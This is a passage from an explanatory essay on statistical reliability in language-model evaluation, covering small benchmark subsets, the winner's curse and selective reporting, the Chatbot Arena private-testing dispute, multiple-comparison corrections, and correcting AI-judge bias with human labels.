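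This matters most for comparisons. The four models rank in the same order on both sets, but Qwen's lead over Llama 4 shrinks from 20 points to 2, and its deficit to GPT-4.1 grows from 6 points to 17.

One of the paper's main findings is that Qwen does worse with its reasoning turned on, but that setting was tested on only 50 of the 1,500 puzzles. McDonald and Emami argue that the finding holds despite the smaller sample, because Qwen solved 12% of those 50 with reasoning on and 36% with it off. This comparison is fair, and the difference is statistically significant no matter how many of the same puzzles Qwen solved in both settings. Reasoning therefore hurt Qwen's performance on those 50, but how much it would hurt on the other 1,450 is unknown.

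The paper also reports a p-value of 0.000015 for the lead of the reasoning model o4-mini over GPT-4.1 on the small set, which can't be right. GPT-4.1 solved 21 puzzles and o4-mini solved 31. The paper reports about 29 puzzles that only one of the two models solved, and with that many, a lead of 10 gives a p-value above 0.05.

### How algorithms choose cases

Cases in a benchmark overlap a great deal in what they measure. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, collected the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance. A model that does well in college chemistry usually does well in high-school chemistry, so testing both adds little. Selection algorithms use the results of "source models" that have already been run on the full test to find a few cases that predict the rest.

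Anchor Points is one such method. For each pair of cases, it calculates how strongly the source models' confidence in the correct answer to one case correlates with their confidence in the correct answer to the other. It then groups cases with strongly correlated confidence and keeps the most central case of each group. A new model answers only these central cases. Its estimated score is its average confidence in the correct answers, with each case weighted by the size of its group.

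Item response theory comes from educational testing. In a simple version, the probability that model j gets case i right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i θ_j − b_i)))

where θ_j is the model's ability, b_i is related to the case's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the case separates strong models from weak ones. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, fit a model of this kind, with several dimensions of ability, to the source models' answers. They then group cases with similar parameters and take the case nearest the centre of each group.

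"tinyBenchmarks" reports that 100 chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU's 14,000 questions with an average error below 2 points. With 100 random questions, the average error would be about 4 points, and getting it down to 2 would take about 400. Choosing questions well can therefore save a lot of computing. But an average error of 2 points in each score is too large for comparing two methods that differ by 2 points, unless both scores are off in the same direction.

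### What small chosen subsets can resolve

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether such subsets ranked pairs of models correctly in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* They used existing results for several hundred models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In each of 50 trials, they usually took 300 models as source models, chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 cases with each method, and compared 50 other models on those subsets. For each subset size, they found the smallest difference in full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

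Ordering two models correctly 80% of the time is a much easier standard than the smallest detectable difference used so far. It takes a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while finding a significant difference with 80% power takes 2.80. Multiplying the gaps that Yauney and colleagues report for random subsets by about 3.3 therefore gives the gaps needed for significance. With 100 random cases from MMLU-Pro, two models had to be 4.4 points apart for a reliable ordering, and would have to be nearly 15 points apart for a reliably significant result.

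With ten cases, Anchor Points did best by far, but even it could not reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. With 100 cases from MMLU-Pro, the advantage over random sampling was smaller, with Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks both needing a gap of 3.7 points and random sampling needing 4.4. Random sampling became competitive at about 250 cases on the three larger benchmarks and at 200 on GPQA. With 500 cases from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling both needed a gap of 2 points.

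Anchor Points was the worst method with 1,000 cases. Nearly half of its groups contained a single case, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark, so a few answers counted for most of the score. The results in *Random Is Almost Enough?* show the same reversal on TruthfulQA. With half of the questions, the average error was 2.35 points for Anchor Points and 1.17 for a random subset.

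The source models and the new ones came from the same leaderboards, and their accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 10% to 59%, which makes most pairs easy to order. Yauney and colleagues therefore also compared 32 models that all had 8 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions. With 25 cases, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to order two models, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Papers on new alignment methods usually compare models of this kind, often built on the same base model.

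Yauney and colleagues found little sign that the algorithms overfit the questions they chose from, which would make a subset predict the old benchmark but not a new one. They checked the subsets against a half of each benchmark that the algorithms hadn't seen. The required gap grew by at most half a point on average when the algorithms chose from the whole benchmark, and by about a point when they chose within each subject separately.

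Unfamiliar models are a bigger problem than unfamiliar questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. A simple baseline beat most of them. It drew a random sample of questions, then predicted the missing answers by regression on the results of source models, which had already been tested on the full benchmark. All the methods relied on the new model resembling the source models. When the new model was stronger than the source models, accuracy dropped markedly, and few methods did better than the plain average of a random sample. According to Zhang and colleagues, prediction fails where people need it most, in testing new models of unknown ability.

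A new alignment method poses a similar difficulty, even when the model is no stronger overall. The method is meant to change which cases the model handles well, but the source models' results show only how performance on different cases was related before the change. Direct evidence on this is scarce because these studies used tests with right and wrong answers. The nearest evidence for personalization comes from recommender systems, which also predict individual tastes. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected whole datasets instead of single cases. Their selection methods beat random choice for time series classification and language tasks, but the gains on 30 recommender datasets were small and mostly not significant.

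Zhang and colleagues propose a way to use predictions without depending on them entirely. The basic form of the method predicts the new model's score on every case, averages the predictions, and adds the average prediction error from a random sample. This correction removes bias from the predictions, and the result is more precise than the sample average alone when the predictions are good. Their version consistently beat the plain average of a random sample, even for models stronger than the source models, but the gains were modest.

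## What happens when only the best results are reported?

Reporting only the best of several results overstates a gain even when every number in the paper is correct. A high score reflects both merit and luck, so picking the highest score partly selects for luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

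### Errors of sign and size

Suppose method A is truly 2 points better than method B, and the standard error of the measured gap is 2.5 points. A paired test with 400 cases has about that standard error if the methods disagree on a quarter of them. The gap is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2.5, or 4.9 points, so any significant result in A's favour overstates the true gap at least 2.4 times. The true gap is 0.8 standard errors, which gives a power of

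P(Z > 1.96 − 0.8) + P(Z < −1.96 − 0.8) = 12.3% + 0.3%, or about 13%

where Z follows the standard bell curve. If 100 teams ran this test, about 13 would find a significant difference. If only those 13 published, readers would see an average gap of about 6 points.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of this problem. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant result points in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. In the example, the Type S error rate is 2.3% and the exaggeration ratio is 3.1. With 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs become a serious problem when it falls below about 10%.

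A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that the true difference is well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

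Calculating Type S and Type M errors requires a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. Published gains from similar methods may be inflated too. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures help with neither design nor interpretation, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) recommends the measures to others but would not usually use them himself, because they still depend on statistical significance. The measures still show why a significant result from a weak test deserves less trust than the same p-value from a strong one.

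### The best of ten variants

The winner's curse can also occur without a significance test, when a team picks the highest score. Suppose a team scores ten equally good variants of a method, each with an independent standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will typically look about 3.8 points better than it is.

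| Variants tried | Average overstatement, standard error 2.5 | Average overstatement, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 12.5 points |

When variants are scored on the same test cases, some of the random error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which one wins. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement for ten variants halves to 1.9 points. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real.

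A comparison is most distorted when authors report the best of ten versions of their own method against a single run of the baseline. If they also report the best of ten similar tries for the baseline, the two overstatements roughly cancel.

### Where choice enters a paper

Reporting only the best results doesn't require dishonesty. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's idea of the garden of forking paths, in which researchers who aren't looking for a particular result can still make reasonable choices that they would have made differently with other data. Experiments with language models involve choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer parsing and metric, and three options for each would give 729 versions of the same experiment. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that rewording prompts can become equivalent to p-hacking,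 or adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance.

Alignment researchers also choose the base model, the random seeds for training, the AI judge and the benchmarks. They may report results for all users or only for a subgroup, such as those with long histories. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that researchers typically choose which competitors to include and usually re-score those competitors themselves.

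A gain reported as "up to" some figure is selected in this way, because it is the largest of several. If a method has no effect on any of five benchmarks and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 2.5 points, the largest gain will still average 2.9 points. The SynthesizeMe paper uses the phrase, and so does *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a well-known critique of selective reporting. Its "up to 112%" is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, achieved with the most favourable training mixture tested.

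### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

That critique is mainly about private testing on Chatbot Arena, which converts people's votes into chess-style ratings. Singh and colleagues found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased model variants there before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found none from academic labs. Providers could publish the best variant without revealing the scores of the others.

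To test how much scores vary by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. *Our response*, from Arena's operators, points out that the intervals overlap and calls the gap statistical noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 11 points. Keeping the better of two identical copies would then add 6 points on average, and keeping the best of 27 would add about 22.

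The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in true strength, so part of the gain was real. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose this spread in strength arbitrarily, and estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula for the best of several scores gives the same boost if each score has a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes.

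Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. It does shrink, but half of it remains if a score combines 3,000 votes from before the choice with 3,000 from after it. Arena promised that if more than ten models were tested in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want every score published and a public limit on private variants. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena says that private testing was open to every provider under a policy published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues kept the finding on private testing in their slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

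### Leaderboards and tuned prompts

Even without private testing, a leaderboard's top score can be too high because it is the best of many noisy scores, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller set of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to estimate the effect at the full number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

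On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the correction was 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven weren't necessarily luck, because the previous record was also a winner's score and so was somewhat inflated too. A paired test of the old leader against the new one would be a better check.

Automatic prompt tuning creates the same problem within a single paper. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small set of test cases. In a preregistered study, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 separate cases by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 cases, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

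*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average bias of 1 to 3 points when the best tuned prompt is scored on the data used to choose it. Part of this reflects the prompt's real advantage rather than luck, because the paper compares its score with something close to a plain average over all the shortlisted prompts. Another of the paper's baselines gives a fairer estimate by repeatedly picking the best prompt on one half of the data and scoring it on the other half. The same-data scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this baseline.

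*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared choosing the best of ten model configurations on the test set with picking one at random. Across 2,047 datasets, choosing the best raised AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.040 on average. This gain combines luck with real differences between configurations.

### How common is selective reporting?

Most direct measurements come from neighbouring fields. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* that researchers could make 46% of the forecasting methods studied look best, and put 77% in the top three, by choosing four suitable datasets. These percentages don't measure how often researchers actually choose datasets this way. The paper also reports that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

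*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined comparison tables in 21 papers on recognising emotions from physiological signals and found that 13 left out at least three earlier models with better results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve fluid flow equations. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

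Two studies looked for selective reporting and found no clear sign of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with those on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting. The test counted a benchmark as reported if even one leading developer had published a score on it, so it could easily miss selective reporting by individual developers. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) covered 1,122 cases and found that authors were no more likely to give computing costs when their AI method had won (p = 0.81).

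Readers usually can't check whether a reported result is the best of several runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is to name one main comparison before seeing any results. Preregistration makes this commitment public. Psychology journals also offer Registered Reports, which they agree to publish whatever the outcome. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96% of standard papers had positive results but only 44% of Registered Reports did. Some of that difference may be because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

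Preregistration is harder to enforce with language models, because a researcher can run a released model many times before registering anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to an analysis of a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers then have to wait for the release, and the new model may behave differently.

Fresh test cases remove the bias in the chosen variant's score, as long as nobody uses them to choose again. But setting cases aside for this test makes the score less precise. If a team with 400 cases uses half to choose and half to test, the standard error rises from 2.5 to 3.5 points and the smallest detectable difference from 7 to about 10. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh cases removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

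Corrections for multiple comparisons keep all the results and demand stronger evidence from each. If two methods are equally good on ten benchmarks and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant difference is 40%. Holm's method sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. For five benchmarks, the limits might apply like this:

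| p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.017 | no | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | no | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | no | 0.05 | no |

With ten comparisons, the strictest Holm limit is 0.005, and reaching it with 80% power takes about 70% more cases than reaching 0.05. The correction must also cover every comparison made. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs among nine models, although the question concerned only the eight neighbouring pairs. Readers cannot correct for unreported comparisons. These methods also adjust only the p-values, so the best of ten equal variants still looks 3.8 points better than it is.

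Hierarchical shrinkage corrects the scores themselves, by pulling each one toward the group average:

corrected score = average + s²/(s² + e²) × (score − average)

Here s² is the variance of the variants' true quality and e² is the variance of the noise. Suppose ten scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the noise in them has a standard deviation of 2.5. Then s² is 3.5² − 2.5² = 12.25 − 6.25 = 6, and the winner keeps 6/12.25, or 49%, of its lead, so a lead of 5.4 points shrinks to 2.6.

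When Hu and Tang applied shrinkage to selection sets of 16 cases, the winners' average advantage was within 0.6 points of its value on separate cases, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. However, a single run gives only a rough estimate of s², and shrinkage lowers the estimate for a truly exceptional variant too much. Leaderboard corrections have similar limits. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but the typical error of a single corrected score was still 1.55 points.

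### Labels or corrections?

Some researchers put more weight on describing results honestly than on correcting them. Gelman and Carlin note that finding unexpected patterns is an important part of data analysis, so nobody can list every worthwhile analysis in advance. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that authors should match their wording to their evidence, which requires no new experiments. Oh checked comparisons between top models on ten benchmarks for three properties that readers may assume from a state-of-the-art claim: a gap that isn't tiny relative to its variation across tasks, wins on more than 60% of tasks, and a ranking that holds when a fifth of the tasks are removed. More than half of the comparisons lacked at least one of these properties.

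Labels suit exploratory work well, because a correction for an unknown number of informal looks at the data would be a guess. They were useful in Hu and Tang's study, where a decline in performance in the exploratory runs, which used three seeds per configuration, did not recur in the preregistered runs. The paper reports both results. But a label helps only if it includes how much was tried. Readers can discount a gain if the paper states "We tested ten prompts and report the best", but not if it only calls the result "exploratory". For a headline claim that one method beats another, even a good label is a poor substitute for fresh test cases, because people will quote the number without the label.

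## Do AI judges and repeated runs enlarge the sample?

Running a model several times, or asking an AI judge for several ratings, makes a score less noisy but adds no test cases. Neither corrects errors that the judge makes consistently. A few hundred human labels can correct them, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding its ratings to those labels helps at most about as much as doubling the number of labels.

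### Cases, answers and ratings

Suppose a test has n cases, the model answers each one K times, and a judge rates each answer R times. The variance of the average score is

σ_case²/n + σ_answer²/(nK) + σ_judge²/(nKR)

As before, the first term is noise from the choice of cases and the second is noise from the model's answers. The third is noise from the judge giving different ratings to the same answer. More answers per case shrink the second and third terms, and more ratings per answer shrink just the third, but only new cases shrink the first.

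For a score near 50%, the three variances might be 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Design | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 cases, one answer, one rating | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 400 cases, one answer, five ratings | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 400 cases, five answers, one rating each | 2,000 | 1.8 points |
| 400 cases, unlimited answers and ratings | – | 1.6 points |
| 2,000 cases, one answer, one rating | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

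If new cases aren't available, it is better to use a fixed number of ratings on new answers than on rerunning the judge. For the three models in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from drawing new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from rerunning the judges.

Extra answers help most in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty but none of the randomness in the answers. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and a paired test that averages over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain is smaller when a model's answers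 vary little, because most of the noise then comes from the choice of questions.

### What an interval over five seeds covers

Many papers run a method with five random seeds and calculate an interval from the spread of the five scores. All five runs use the same cases, so the spread leaves out the first term of the formula. In the example with 400 cases, the five scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the standard error of their average would be 0.9. The standard error for a claim about new cases is twice that, 1.8.

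If a model always gave the same answers, the interval over seeds would have no width. Wang imagines two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them would never change the result, but asking another 100 questions easily could. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an AI agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its intervals only on variation between runs.

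Five scores also give a poor estimate of their spread, with the standard deviation typically off by about a third. A better method is to calculate the variance of the five answers to each question and then average over the questions. With 100 coin-flip questions, this makes the estimated variance about 500 times less variable. For a standard error that also covers new questions, an analyst can average the five scores for each question and then calculate the standard error across questions.

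Retraining a model with a different seed can shift its answers to many questions at once, so training seeds need separate treatment. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Statistically significant differences appeared more often than chance would predict on one question-answering test, and less often on HellaSwag. If retraining shifts the whole score with variance σ_train², the average over S training runs has an extra variance of σ_train²/S, which more test cases don't reduce. A claim that a training method is better, unlike a claim about one released model, therefore needs several training runs as well as enough test cases.

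### Ten ratings of the same answer

The last term of the formula covers only the part of the judge's error that changes from one rating to the next. A judge that misreads an answer often misreads it the same way again, and averaging its ratings does not remove this repeated error.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* used 52,500 judgments to measure how much information repeated ratings add. Seven open-weight models checked 250 answers against human labels, ten times under each of three prompts. At the median design effect, the ten ratings contained as much information as about 1.4 independent ones, so treating them as independent makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small. Given how correlated the ratings were, even an unlimited number would have contained only as much information as 1.04 to 3.13 independent ones, depending on the model,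 prompt and test set. Larger models did not clearly produce more independent ratings.

Majority voting also helps little when ratings are highly correlated. In the paper's simulations, 30% of answers were correct, and the judge accepted 15% of the wrong answers and rejected 10% of the correct ones. A single rating per answer overstated the share of correct answers by 7 to 8 points. A majority vote over ten independent ratings removed almost all of this error. But when the ratings had a correlation of 0.9, the vote overstated the share by 8.2 points, the same as a single rating.

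A few repeats can still be worthwhile if a judge is inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 45% of the variance in judges' scores came from differences between ratings of the same question.

### Errors that no sample size removes

Switching judges can change a score far more than rerunning the same judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed several judges' ratings on AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe answers. Differences in the judges' strictness made up 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement over particular answers added 16.7%. Because a judge is about equally strict on every case, adding cases doesn't reduce the error from strictness. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), this error accounted for more than 94% of the variance of the overall score on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, at the default setting.

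If one judge scores both methods, its general strictness cancels out of the difference. A preference for one method's style does not.

Suppose an AI judge compares methods A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks A on 55% of them. The usual 95% interval is 54.0% to 56.0%. People then label another 200 prompts of the same kind. They pick A on 90, and the judge also picks A on 81 of those. They pick B on the other 110, and the judge also picks B on 77 of those. The judge's sensitivity, the rate at which it picks A when people do, is q₁ = 81/90 = 0.9. Its specificity, the rate at which it picks B when people do, is q₀ = 77/110 = 0.7.

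If people prefer A at a rate θ, the judge picks A at the rate

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 41.7%

This judge would have given A a win rate of 60% if A and B were equally good, so the observed 55% suggests that A is probably worse than B. If the judge's errors were balanced instead, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, the observed 55% would correspond to a true win rate of 58% and would understate A's lead.

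The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it with an interval that includes the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. With N judged prompts, and m₁ and m₀ human labels for A and B, the variance is approximately

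[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In the example, the corrected interval runs from 32.2% to 51.2%. Nearly all of its width comes from the 200 human labels, so having the AI judge score a million prompts would barely narrow it. The human labels alone give an estimate of 45%, with a narrower interval of 38.1% to 51.9%.

Lee and colleagues found the same on real data. They corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena produced a corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone. A judge with balanced errors has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on AlpacaEval, an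 easier test.

The correction can also fail when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model and apply them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened this mistaken gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, although it did better with Qwen's. Separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which included zero but was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

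Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement between judges and people on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

### Can judges rate personalized answers?

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested AI judges on personalized answers. Five language models each wrote a generic answer and one that used facts about the user that people had judged relevant. Three annotators rated the pairs from 1 to 5, with scores above 3 favouring the personalized answer. All three rated the same 367 combinations of item and user fact, which gives 1,101 judgments from only 80 items.

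The annotators found 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The annotators' average rating was 3.18, while the five AI judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The judges' rank correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

The judges' results look better given that the annotators' ratings had a correlation of only 0.325 with each other. If the annotators' disagreements were independent noise, a fourth annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three, and the best judges were not far below that. Disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the low figures, though, since a judge that predicted the consensus perfectly would reach about 0.77. The best judges can't be ranked from these data, because even with 367 independent ratings,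 the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.3 would run from about 0.2 to 0.4.

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation with people (0.376) but also the most inflated scores (4.02), so a judge's correlation with people doesn't show whether it is biased. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while people showed almost no such preference. A method that mentions users' details more often could therefore score higher with these judges even if people liked its answers no better. The annotators were also rating on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have judged differently.

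### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average score by its average error on cases that people have also labelled, like the earlier correction for predicted benchmark scores. Let J̄_N be the judge's average score on N cases without human labels, and let H̄ and J̄_n be the human and judge averages on n other cases that have both. The basic estimate is

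J̄_N + (H̄ − J̄_n)

In the example this is 55% + (45% − 57%), or 43%. The estimate is unbiased if the n cases are a random sample of the same population, but with a poor judge it can be noisier than the human labels alone. A weight λ solves this:

θ̂ = H̄ + λ(J̄_N − J̄_n)

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the basic version. The best λ is the covariance between human and judge scores, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. This gives

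Var(θ̂) = (σ_H²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

where σ_H² is the variance of the human scores and r is the correlation between human and judge scores. In the example, r is 0.60 and the best λ is 0.59.

| Method | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 55.0% | 54.0–56.0% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 41.7% | 32.2–51.2% |
| Human labels alone, 200 prompts | 45.0% | 38.1–51.9% |
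| Prediction-powered inference | 43.8% | 38.3–49.3% |

Only the last method gives both a valid interval and a significant result. Combining the judge's 10,000 labels with the 200 human labels gave about as much information as 311 human labels would alone.

One advantage of the sensitivity and specificity correction is that it can use human labels from a dataset where A wins at a different rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same there. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the population under test, and usually new ones for every model. Fiedler found it the most reliable of the methods compared, but in the biology test it overestimated Gemma's lead as 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels.

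### The factor-of-two limit

By the variance formula, n human labels combined with unlimited judge labels give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better under its assumptions. It also proves that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

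Suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all of the 10% of answers that are wrong, plus another 10% that are correct. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, r² is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. A judge that approved every answer would also agree with people 90% of the time, but its verdicts would add no information.

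The proof assumes that:

- human and judge scores are both binary, such as right or wrong
- the human labels are a random sample of the cases
- the method is unbiased and doesn't model which prompts the judge gets wrong

The factor-of-two limit assumes that the judge agrees with people no more often than the model is right. This assumption suits accuracy tests of the newest models, where judging an answer is about as hard as giving one, but it often fails for win rates. In the example, A wins about 44% of the time and the judge agrees with people 79% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply. The gain is still only about 1.6, because the limit based on r² holds with or without this assumption. For two closely matched methods and a judge with balanced errors, the gain exceeds two only if agreement is above 85%.

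In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain mostly stayed below two, even where the theorem's limit was higher. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MT-Bench it never did. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, to slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. Larger gains are possible if judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each human label worth up to four.

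Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For judges of personalized answers, treating the best rank correlation that Zhang and colleagues found as r gives an r² of only 0.14. At that level, 200 human labels combined with unlimited judge labels would be about as informative as 233 human labels.

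## Do the gains claimed in personalization papers stand up?

Some of the gains hold up and some don't, and the size of the dataset doesn't indicate which. The result of a study with only 50 participants holds up even if each person counts as a single case. A 4.4-point gain on a benchmark that started from 13,383 users was measured on 284 test pairs and could be due to chance. In the paper with the largest dataset, one of the two proposed methods clearly beats its baseline in AI-judged tests, but the other has a clear lead on only one of four benchmarks.

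### Who are the users?

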